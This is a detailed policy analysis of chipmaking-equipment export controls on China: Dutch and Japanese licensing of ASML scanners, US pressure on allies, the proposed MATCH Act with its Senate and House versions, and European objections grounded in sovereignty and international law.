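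The Dutch then added a second test, which Japan had left out, so that a scanner needed a licence only if its overlay was 1.50 nm or less. Overlay measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. It matters most for advanced chips, because a fab that exposes the same layer several times must align every exposure with the others.

According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*, ASML announced that the rule covered the NXT:2000i and its later immersion machines, and that the Dutch government controlled none of its other systems except EUV. ASML could therefore still sell the older NXT:1980i to any Chinese buyer. Japan had a smaller share of the immersion scanner market but adopted a stricter rule with no overlay limit, so a Japanese machine of similar quality to the NXT:1980i would have needed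 a licence.

Like the Japanese rule, the Dutch one names no country. It applies to all exports from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the European Union. Its explanatory note says that advanced chips can contribute to weapons systems and that the government needs to check who will use the machines, and for what, before they leave. The government relied on a provision of EU law that lets a member state control unlisted goods on public security grounds. Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) adds that Dutch customs handles the applications and can attach conditions. The government expected 24 applications at first and 20 a year after that. Those figures probably understate the number of machines, since one EU export licence can cover several items for the same customer.

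Chinese fabs had months of warning before the rules took effect. According to a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data cited by CSIS, imports of chipmaking tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, most of them from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase would have happened anyway because China was building fabs quickly, but the timing and the origin of the machines fit CSIS's view that buyers were stockpiling.

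### Which government licensed the NXT:1980i

In October 2023, six weeks after the Dutch rule took effect, the US Commerce Department used its zero de minimis limit to claim authority over ASML's NXT:1980i, an older model that the Dutch rule did not cover. ASML then had to apply to two governments for licenses. The Dutch government required them for sales of the NXT:2000i and later models to any buyer outside the EU, while the US required them for the NXT:1980i only when it was going to advanced fabs.

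On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had also partly revoked a licence to ship two of the newer machines, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China. The government could do this because the 2023 regulation lets the minister withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy.

On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1980i scanner. The Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) extended the licence requirement to scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. This time the government gave one day's notice, which left no time to stockpile. It expected nine extra licence applications at first and five a year afterwards.

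Reinette Klever, then minister for foreign trade, presented the change as a Dutch decision. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), she said she had acted for security reasons, because technological advances had increased the risks of exporting these machines. The announcement does not mention the United States or China, and it states that case-by-case licensing is not an export ban.

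ASML described the same change as mainly administrative. It told the Dutch technology magazine Computable that it would now apply to the Dutch government for export licences under the updated requirements, in line with American regulations, and that it expected no effect on its revenue. On paper, the Dutch rule was much broader than the American one it replaced, because it covered ordinary fabs as well as advanced ones. ASML's forecast makes sense if it expected the Dutch government to keep approving sales to ordinary fabs. The government seems to have done so, since the House Select Committee found that those fabs could still buy the machine a year later.

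The change therefore did more to give the Dutch government control over the licence than to reduce China's access to the machine. It also fitted the exemption that the United States introduced that month for countries with equivalent controls.

| Immersion scanner | Before September 2023 | September 2023 | October 2023 | From September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i and later | No Dutch licence needed | Dutch licence for any buyer outside the EU | Unchanged | Unchanged |
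| NXT:1980i | No Dutch licence needed | No Dutch licence needed | US licence for advanced fabs | Dutch licence for any buyer outside the EU |

### The bargain of 2024

Besides control of another scanner, the Biden administration by then wanted ASML, Tokyo Electron and other toolmakers to stop servicing equipment in certain advanced Chinese fabs, according to a Bloomberg report of July 2024. Bloomberg also suggested that Washington was threatening to use the direct product rule if allied governments did not add restrictions. Two weeks later Reuters reported that the coming American rule would exempt toolmakers from several allied countries, including ASML. *Reuters: ASML exempt from upcoming US export rule update* (van Gerven, 2024), in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, covers both reports. Neither the threat nor the early promise of an exemption appears in the published regulations.

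The exemption itself became public on 2 December 2024, as part of Commerce's two new direct product rules.

The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy memo written the next day, predicted that Japan and the Netherlands would announce related controls within weeks in exchange for their exemptions. The American text imposes no such condition, and the memo cites no source for the claim.

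Later events support the memo. The Dutch government published a longer list on 15 January 2025, and Japan released its own proposal for public comment the same month. According to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, the Japanese draft tightened restrictions on testing and measurement tools, design software, materials and chips.

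The content of the new lists is stronger evidence of coordination than their timing. In December Commerce had restricted equipment that raises the output of controlled DUV scanners. The Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (January 2025) added equipment that lets a listed scanner process at least 1% more wafers an hour, and Japan added equipment for upgrading lithography machines. Three governments thus adopted these unusual controls within months of each other. According to the Dutch gazette, the affected companies had taken part in the preparations. That work probably began before the American rule appeared, in which case the governments had settled at least some of the terms in advance.

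In the exchange, the Netherlands and Japan kept the right to license their own companies' exports, and Washington got longer Dutch and Japanese control lists without enforcing the direct product rule against ASML or Tokyo Electron. Neither ally adopted a general ban on servicing, which had been the main subject of the reported threat.

### Longer lists and another warning

The Dutch additions took effect on 1 April 2025. They covered machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers, tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, two kinds of cleaning equipment and several more kinds of deposition tool. They also covered software for computational lithography, which models how a pattern will print so that engineers can correct the design. The government justified the changes by citing "the latest technological insights" and again did not mention the United States.

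Japan issued its final rule on 3 April, which took effect on 28 May. METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025) lists new entries for equipment used in wafer inspection, overlay measurement, laser heat treatment, and etching vertical connections through silicon. Another entry covers nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern into the resist and so avoids the need for the optical machines that the earlier rules restricted. The ministry also added computational lithography software and design programs for multiple patterning, the repeated exposure of a single layer. China's Ministry of Commerce objected on the day of publication and promised "necessary measures", according to Bloomberg Law's *China Vows to Respond to Japan’s Chips Export Controls* (2025).

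The new lists did not satisfy the US government. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of Commerce in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that other countries could not be allowed to undermine American controls by backfilling. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025), citing Nikkei, reports that he threatened unilateral action if governments including the Dutch and Japanese did not comply. This threat is better established than the one in 2024 because a named official made it in public. It also shows that the Trump administration continued to press a demand made under the Biden administration.

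Kessler did not say which restrictions the allies had failed to match. Van Gerven suggested that Kessler meant limits on servicing, which the Dutch government reportedly still allowed. That would fit the history of the talks, but "backfilling" normally refers to sales, so Kessler may have meant sales too.

The remaining changes of 2025 affected who made the rules more than what they covered. In November the European Union's revised dual-use list took over several Dutch entries, including the one for the NXT:2000i and later scanners. According to the Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (November 2025), the NXT:1980i class, the scanner upgrades, the inspection and cleaning tools and most of the deposition tools remained under Dutch national control. Exporters now needed a licence to ship an NXT:2000i or later scanner from any EU country,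 but the requirement for the NXT:1980i still came only from Dutch rules. Japan also revised its lists that month, but METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) contains no new entries for chipmaking tools.

### What remained open at the start of 2026

After seven years of talks, the three countries had similar lists of restricted machines. They differed more on who could buy the machines and what happened after the sale.

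An American company needs a licence to supply even an unlisted tool to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, and Commerce will normally refuse. The Dutch and Japanese governments have narrower powers to stop such sales. CSIS found that EU countries lack American-style end-user controls and have to use sanctions to restrict a particular firm. Japan's end-user list covers only organisations connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. No ally had publicly applied end-user controls to Chinese chip firms. A toolmaker in either country could therefore sell an advanced Chinese fab any machine that fell just outside the technical limits, such as a Dutch immersion scanner with an overlay above 2.40 nm.

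Allied controls also depend on where goods are exported from. CSIS describes a precedent from 2019, when Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Toolmakers would find this harder with listed machines, because the Netherlands and Japan also control the technology needed to make them. No similar control would prevent a company from moving production of an unlisted tool.

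Allied controls on servicing differ from American ones more in practice than in law. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has an equivalent of the American rule that bars US persons from supporting advanced chipmaking in China. But Dutch rules require licences to export specially designed parts for listed scanners and the software and technology needed to use them, even for machines already in China. The Dutch government could therefore obstruct much of ASML's servicing without a new regulation, by refusing licences for parts and software. It would have no comparable power over an engineer who travels to China to repair a machine with parts already there. CSIS argues more generally that limited legal powers cannot fully explain why allied controls are weaker, since both governments used existing law when they chose to act.

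| Sale or service to China | US rules | Dutch rules | Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Licence for any buyer; Dutch shipments exempt | Licence needed; grants stopped in 2019 | No Japanese maker; some related equipment listed |
| Newer immersion scanners | Licence for any buyer; Dutch and Japanese shipments exempt | Licence for any buyer | Licence for any buyer |
| NXT:1980i class | Licence for listed advanced fabs; Dutch and Japanese shipments exempt | Licence for any buyer, decided case by case | Licence for any buyer |
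| Deposition, cleaning and inspection tools | Licence for any buyer for the most advanced types; by end user for others | Licence for listed types | Licence for listed types |
| Unlisted tools for an advanced fab | Licence for American tools, normally refused | No licence unless weapons or military controls apply | No licence unless weapons or military controls apply |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Licence for any item on the Commerce Control List | Licence only if the part itself is listed | Licence only if the part itself is listed |
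| Servicing in an advanced fab | US persons need a licence | No general restriction on staff; licence for listed parts, software and technology | No general restriction on staff; licence for listed goods, software and technology |

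## The case for compelling allies to match American controls

By the start of 2026 the Netherlands and Japan controlled most of the same machines as the United States, but neither had a general rule against servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs or selling those fabs unlisted tools. To close that gap, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, and Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, led the companion bill in the House. The bill would require Commerce to extend American controls to allied toolmakers if their governments did not align their own controls within a fixed period. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets.

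The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) treats compulsion as a fallback. Its opening describes a diplomatic agreement, supported by positive incentives, as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment." Supporters argue that allies will be more willing to sign such an agreement if they know the consequences of refusing.

### Sales that American firms lose and China still gets

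A ban that applies only to American companies costs them sales without depriving China of chipmaking tools. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts's office complains that allied companies supply tools and servicing that American firms are barred from selling. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) that if one supplier leaves the market and another expands, the controls are only as strong as the weakest link.

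Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in an endorsement published by Senator Pete Ricketts's office, ranks chipmaking equipment as the largest Dutch export to China, the second-largest Japanese export and the third-largest American one. This explains why allies are reluctant to match American controls. The ranking also shows that American toolmakers still sell a great deal to China, mostly because US rules let them supply many fabs that make older chips. The imbalance is therefore real but limited to advanced fabs and certain tools. McGuire also claims that China has exploited the gaps to buy "hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools", which looks too high. The House Select Committee counted $38 billion in Chinese purchases from the five leading toolmakers in 2024 and about $23 billion in 2022, and those totals include machines for older chips.

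The imbalance is greatest in servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* expects the bill to have its largest effect there, because ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. US persons need a licence to do the same work in an advanced Chinese fab. FDD Action, an advocacy organisation, claims in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) that ending servicing and tightening sales rules could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years, though estimates of the effect vary.

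Supporters also regard slow negotiation as harmful in itself. The Foundation for American Innovation counts 9 to 11 months between the American controls of October 2022 and the Japanese and Dutch rules of 2023, and Chinese imports of chipmaking tools rose sharply before those rules took effect. A public deadline also gives buyers warning, but it would limit how long they could keep buying. Chinese fabs have known about the MATCH Act since April 2026 and would have several more months to place orders after it passed.

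Firms can also evade controls that name them by buying under other names. Ricketts describes existing controls as a patchwork that Beijing evades through front companies. Lawmakers also want to stop the big Chinese chipmakers from buying equipment for older fabs and later moving it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. A countrywide control avoids both problems because the seller does not have to work out who the buyer is or where the machine will end up.

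The bill would also write restrictions on the largest Chinese chipmakers into law. Commerce now has to assess their subsidiaries case by case and can choose to approve licences, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains. Under the bill, a subsidiary created next year would fall under the restrictions automatically. The bill would also limit the White House, because Commerce could not suspend an act of Congress as it suspended its own Affiliates Rule in November 2025.

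### Why a deadline might work where warnings did not

Washington threatened its allies in 2024, reportedly, and again in 2025, openly. But Commerce exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its December 2024 rules, so either government could reasonably expect another exemption. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a statutory duty to act would turn the threat into "a credible commitment."

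A simple calculation shows why credibility matters so much here. Suppose that aligning would cost an ally's toolmakers 100 units of Chinese revenue. If the ally refuses and Washington extends its controls, the toolmakers lose the same 100, and the ally loses perhaps another 20 because American officials now decide on its exports. If p is the probability that Washington acts, then

expected cost of refusing = p × (100 + 20) = 120p.

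Aligning costs less only if 120p is more than 100, so p must exceed about 83%. An ally that thought Washington had an even chance of acting would refuse. A harsher penalty has a limited effect because most of the loss comes from the Chinese sales, which disappear either way. Incentives help more. Compensation worth 30 units would reduce the cost of aligning to 70 and the threshold to about 58%. The numbers are hypothetical, but they show why the bill's supporters emphasize certainty so heavily and why the Senate text also mentions incentives.

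According to *MATCHing Policy to Strategy*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the Chinese market, even if it shares the long-term concern. A common deadline would reassure the Dutch that Japan faced the same demand. It would also apply to Germany, where Zeiss makes the precision optics for lithography machines.

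CNAS concedes that allies may resent the use of extraterritorial powers and calls the diplomatic cost "real but justified." It reasons that the alliances have survived tariffs and sudden reversals in US trade policy, so another firm step is unlikely to break them. But that history could also have left allied governments less willing to accept further pressure, and CNAS offers no evidence on this point. It argues more convincingly that toolmakers should be able to replace some of their lost Chinese revenue, because demand for AI chips is growing quickly and the new fabs that make them will need equipment.

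CNAS argues that the present arrangement already helps China build its own tools, because Chinese engineers learn from the foreign machines they buy and from the people who service them. It is responding to some opponents' claim that tighter controls would push China to build its own.

CNAS also thinks the United States has to accept more of the cost by tightening its own chip controls. Washington was asking allied toolmakers to give up Chinese revenue while American companies could still sell some advanced AI chips to China, which CNAS calls "a hard ask."

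### From a list of tools to American control

Under the U.S. Senate text, the Commerce and State departments would have 60 days from enactment to give Congress a list of chokepoint tools and restricted facilities. They would have to announce that they had submitted the list, but not publish it. The controls apply to "countries of concern", which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

A tool or component goes on the list if no country of concern can make a comparable one in sufficient volume. The Senate text defines sufficient volume as 75% of current demand from all countries of concern. A tool is comparable if an advanced chipmaker outside those countries would be at least as willing to use it as to use the market leader's product, given the cost, speed, reliability and precision of each.

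A tool stays off the list only if it passes both tests. Suppose fabs in the countries of concern want 100 etchers of a certain type each year, and Chinese firms can build 70 that are as good as the best foreign model. The etcher goes on the list because 70 machines is less than 75% of demand. It would also be listed if Chinese firms could build all 100 but chipmakers elsewhere would still prefer the foreign model. The Senate text applies the tests as of the date of enactment, so on a literal reading, later Chinese progress would not remove a tool.

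Some tools go on the list automatically, including all immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition equipment, and tools for making vertical connections through silicon. A countrywide control would cover ASML's NXT:1980i, which American rules now restrict only for certain buyers.

The restricted facilities include any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, every Chinese toolmaker, and every facility of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, whatever it produces. The Senate definition also covers companies with joint ventures or joint research agreements with any of these firms, which could affect some businesses outside China.

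Talks with allies would start as soon as the bill became law. American diplomats would ask each supplier country to impose countrywide controls on the listed tools and adopt a policy of refusing licences to supply or service the restricted facilities. Policies with the same practical effect would also be acceptable. After 90 days, the departments would brief Congress on the talks, the countries that had not yet acted, and possible incentives.

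The main deadline comes at 150 days. By then, the two departments must certify for each supplier country either that the country has put the required controls in place or that diplomacy has failed. To certify failure, they must state that they have exhausted the available channels and that further delay would materially undermine US national security. Commerce must also tighten its controls on American-made tools by the same date, whether or not the allies have acted.

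If diplomacy has failed, Commerce must extend countrywide controls to the ally's listed tools and prohibit sales of anything the United States can regulate to the restricted facilities. It could claim authority over the finished machine or restrict the use of an essential component. For example, Commerce could allow Cymer to send light sources to ASML only for scanners that will not go to China.

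Commerce must also require a licence for servicing at the restricted facilities, and refuse it as a matter of policy. The bill defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice, so a Dutch engineer might need American permission to help SMIC fix a scanner over the phone.

The departments can postpone the certification once, by up to 90 days, if the defence and energy secretaries agree. They must show that the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls, and tell Congress how they are preventing stockpiling in the meantime.

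An ally that aligns its rules later can be released from the American controls, although Commerce may keep them in place. If the ally is then found to have materially weakened its rules, Commerce has 60 days from that finding to reimpose the controls.

### The zero de minimis clause and foreign-owned fabs

The bill applies to items that are subject to American export regulations or that Commerce could bring under them. These include foreign goods with any American content, so the ordinary 25% limit would no longer exempt a Dutch scanner with a few American parts from American authority.

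The Senate text counts any American content, so a ten-dollar American fastener that needs no export licence could bring the whole scanner under US rules. The House *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner offered as a replacement for the original House bill, counts only controlled content, as current rules do.

Both texts also cover foreign machines that contain chips presumably made with American technology, much like the direct product rules of December 2024. To escape these controls, a toolmaker would have to replace its American parts and find chips made without American equipment. The zero limit that Commerce set in 2023 did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The MATCH Act would demand more, because a listed machine can still go to China if the ally approves the licence.

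Countrywide controls would not apply to fabs in China that exist when the bill becomes law, as long as a company based outside the countries of concern still owns and operates them. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have such fabs and could keep buying listed tools for them, subject to any other American rules. A new fab would not qualify, and an existing one would lose the exception if a Chinese company bought it. It is unclear from the wording whether an extension to an existing fab would be covered.

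The exception protects allied chipmakers from losing factories they have already built. Listed tools would still enter China, however, so officials would need to check that the tools stayed in the exempt fabs.

### How the Senate and House texts differ

The House substitute of April 2026 gives allies more time and Commerce more discretion.

| Provision | U.S. Senate text | U.S. House of Representatives substitute |
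|---|---|---|
| List of tools and facilities | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Waiver | Once, up to 90 days | Once, up to 60 days |
| Test of Chinese supply | 75% of demand, with comparable tools | "High volume", with comparable tools |
| Sales to restricted facilities | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted facilities | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no explicit policy of denial |
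| Named chipmakers | All facilities of five Chinese firms | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if US end-user controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026 |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

The House substitute does not name Huawei or Hua Hong, though it would cover any of their fabs in China that made advanced chips. It also does not define "high volume", so officials could decide that Chinese output was sufficient at well below 75% of demand, or set a higher threshold. Unlike the Senate text, it does not tie the test to the date of enactment.

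The House version is stricter in one respect. Under the Senate text, Commerce has to extend controls only once officials certify that diplomacy has failed. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could delay that certification, although it would violate the statutory deadline. Under the House version, Commerce must act unless officials certify that every supplier country has aligned. Officials would still have to list the countries that had not, but they would not have to certify that diplomacy had failed. This makes the threat more automatic, which the supporters' argument depends on.

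The House substitute also gives American toolmakers more protection. It states that nothing in it directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match, and it prohibits any use of the waiver that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. These clauses reflect the sponsors' concern with fair competition as well as China's access to tools.

### What would happen to a Netherlands that did not align

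Suppose that the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the Dutch government refused to change its rules.

| Date in 2027 | Senate text | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Congress receives the list | |
| 1 April | Briefing names the Netherlands as not aligned | Congress receives the list |
| 1 May | | Report names the Netherlands as not aligned |
| 31 May | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed | |
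| 29 August | Latest date if officials had granted a waiver | Officials list the Netherlands as not aligned |
| 28 October | | Latest date if Commerce had granted a waiver |

The Dutch government in this example takes no steps towards alignment, so it would not qualify for a waiver. Commerce would have to write the new regulations after 31 May under the Senate text, or after 29 August under the House substitute. Neither text sets a deadline for finishing them, but Commerce can change its export rules without advance notice.

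The Dutch exemption would then no longer cover the restricted sales. ASML now needs only a Dutch licence to sell an NXT:1980i to an unlisted Chinese fab making 28 nm chips. After the extension it would also need an American licence, which Commerce would normally refuse. ASML's engineers would need American permission to maintain scanners already installed at SMIC, including machines the company sold lawfully years earlier.

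A more cooperative Dutch government might still struggle to meet the Senate deadline. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took almost six months to bring its first rule into force and the Netherlands took about seven. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. The Dutch can act faster when they only need to extend an existing list, as they did with one day's notice in September 2024. End-user controls would be harder, because EU countries lack American-style powers to impose them.

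### What the argument assumes

Supporters assume that allied controls are weaker mainly because allied governments do not want their companies to lose sales. If so, a credible penalty should persuade them to tighten controls. CSIS's finding that limited legal powers cannot fully explain the difference fits this view. But where a government needs new legislation, a deadline cannot guarantee that its parliament will pass it.

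Supporters also expect allied governments to give in, or at least expect their companies to obey American law. The Netherlands and Japan did adopt longer control lists after American pressure in 2023 and 2024, but neither accepted a general ban on servicing. Perhaps they doubted the threat, as supporters believe. They may also have objected to this demand more strongly than to the others. If so, a firmer threat could lead to a confrontation.

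The argument holds only if China is too far behind to replace the tools but close enough to catching up that the gaps are urgent. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a report that Huawei would make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. The Foundation estimates that this would equal less than 1% of American-designed chip production after adjusting for quality, which suggests that the existing restrictions still leave China far behind despite their gaps. Its case for new restrictions therefore depends on where Chinese production is heading, and it cites SMIC's progress beyond 7 nm and CXMT's rapid growth in high-bandwidth memory.

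The claim that China cannot replace foreign tools is strongest for immersion lithography, where Chinese firms planned to deliver only about five machines in 2026. It is weaker for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers already supply more than 40% of domestic purchases. A 75% threshold could keep American and allied companies out of these markets even after Chinese firms had won most of the sales.

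### The bill's route into the annual defence package

Sponsors of other bills like to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy, because Congress passes it every year. In June 2026 Baumgartner proposed adding the 240-day text to the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Under his revision, officials had to consult allies when drawing up the list and could submit some certifications to Congress confidentially.

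*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's own defence bill would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips through the manager's amendment, a package of changes from the bill's leaders. By then the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three with significant bipartisan support, while the administration had taken no public position. Senate Democrats had just blocked debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the Iran war. The House passed its $1.15 trillion version that month, mostly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

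Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November the Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this a significant endorsement. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed.

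The version in the final talks appears to be a compromise. Faisal reports that it gave allies 150 days, as in the Senate text, but that negotiators had replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. The permission requirement is closer to the House substitute. Congressional leaders had not yet released the package, so it was unclear whether the 75% test or the five-year limit had survived. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would partly meet CNAS's call for tighter American chip controls.

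On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might not be included in the defence bill. Despite Scott's approval, Congress might not consider the Act until 2027 if it could not amend it in time. Gallego still expected enough political support for further restrictions on China's access to advanced chip technology. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, was due in Washington that week to try to stop the Act.

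## The case for leaving controls to agreement between governments

The Dutch government agrees with Washington that China should not have the best chipmaking tools, and it has licensed no EUV shipments there since 2019. But it objects to the United States deciding what Dutch companies may sell. The European Commission and several EU governments have objected to the MATCH Act on the same grounds. They argue partly from international law and partly from the practical claim that governments enforce controls better when they have chosen them.

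### The Dutch campaign of 2026

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, took his government's objections to Washington in June 2026, where he met Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*. He said afterwards that export controls work best "when countries cooperate out of conviction". He also said the bill concerned the core of the Dutch economy, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). ASML had earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26% and 36% of its revenue, so he was openly defending a commercial interest as well as a principle. A week before the talks, Bloomberg had reported that Lutnick accused ASML of getting around the existing restrictions and said that one of its most sophisticated machines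 had reached China, which ASML denied.

That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia have joined too. The Dutch government hoped that joining would convince Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026), but Congress was not convinced. The MATCH Act's sponsors wanted allies to refuse particular sales and stop servicing particular fabs, and joining Pax Silica committed the Dutch to neither. The initiative might still be a useful place to negotiate common controls, since it brings the United States together with three countries that make chipmaking tools.

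Dutch objections grew sharper in November, as the bill came closer to passing. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) quotes Sjoerdsma telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He called it a matter of national interest, according to *Kabinet over Match Act* (Nieuws.nl, 2026). The same day, almost every party present backed a motion asking Congress not to pass the bill in its current form. *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) names only one MP in the debate who did not sign, a member of the far-right PVV. The motion states that the two countries share the same security concerns and that Dutch export policy is already very strict.

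The Dutch lower house's foreign trade committee then wrote directly to the US Congress, an unusual step for a national parliament. It warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion (Nieuws.nl, *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen*, 2026). On 4 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who had already criticised the bill alongside President Macron in Paris, announced a second letter, this one from the cabinet. He called the bill unnecessary, given the rules and agreements already in place (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

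Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Several ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, who joined by video. In *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, summarizes a POLITICO report and quotes Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, as saying, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He offered Washington closer coordination "on an equal footing" and did not threaten in those remarks to use the EU's legal instruments against foreign coercion. The French trade minister said only that Europe would see what Congress decided.

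Šefčovič also said that European controls had "no leakage". He may be right if he meant that companies obey the rules, but the rules themselves leave gaps, since a European toolmaker can still sell an advanced Chinese fab any machine that falls outside the technical limits.

The public opposition was mostly European. Japan's trade minister made a similar point about sovereignty in 2023, when he denied coordinating Japan's rule on chipmaking tools with the United States, but his statement is weak evidence of the Japanese government's view of the MATCH Act.

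Sjoerdsma stated the principle in December: "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy." He added that Dutch companies decide for themselves where they export, which is an overstatement. ASML already needs a Dutch licence to ship an immersion scanner anywhere outside the EU, and the dispute is about which government should issue the licence.

### Four possible grounds for American jurisdiction

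A state can generally make whatever laws it thinks necessary for its own territory. To regulate conduct abroad, it needs a genuine connection to that conduct, because its laws would otherwise intrude on another state's sovereignty. Voetelink sets out the connections that customary international law accepts, meaning the rules that states follow in practice and regard as binding. Suppose ASML builds a scanner in the Netherlands, fits it with control chips from a Taiwanese fab that uses American equipment, and sells it to a fab in Shanghai. There are four grounds on which the United States might claim authority over the sale. (A fifth, universal jurisdiction, covers crimes such as piracy and genocide.)

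A state may regulate conduct that begins abroad if an essential part of it is completed in the state's own territory, but no part of this sale takes place in the United States.

In antitrust cases, American courts extended the territorial principle to foreign conduct with a "direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable" economic effect at home. The EU cannot easily reject this test, since one of its own courts accepted a similar one in a 1999 merger case. But a chipmaking scanner would affect the United States only after a fab used it to make AI chips, someone trained a military system on those chips, and China used that system against American interests. Teter considers the causal chains behind the direct product rule too remote and speculative to pass the effects test.

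The United States can regulate its nationals wherever they work, so it has a sound basis for restricting an American engineer at ASML. ASML itself is Dutch, because a corporation generally has the nationality of the place where it is incorporated. The Commerce Department relies on the technology's American origin, but Voetelink points out that an object cannot have a nationality in the way a person does.

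**Protection of the state.** A state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or other vital interests, such as espionage or the counterfeiting of its currency. The US government relies on this principle. Voetelink concludes that it can justify the direct product rules in general, but he finds the China rules of 2022 harder to justify this way, because developing AI technology is "a far cry" from spying. He gives weight to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian technology towards military use. He also warns that there is no exhaustive list of vital interests, so a state could abuse the principle by defining security too broadly.

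Teter argues that the Entity List versions of the rule probably violate international law, or soon will. A state must invoke national security in good faith, and Teter sees two signs of bad faith. Some versions cover goods that nobody considers dangerous, such as old laptops. The Trump administration also suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earth exports, which Teter regards as an economic bargain.

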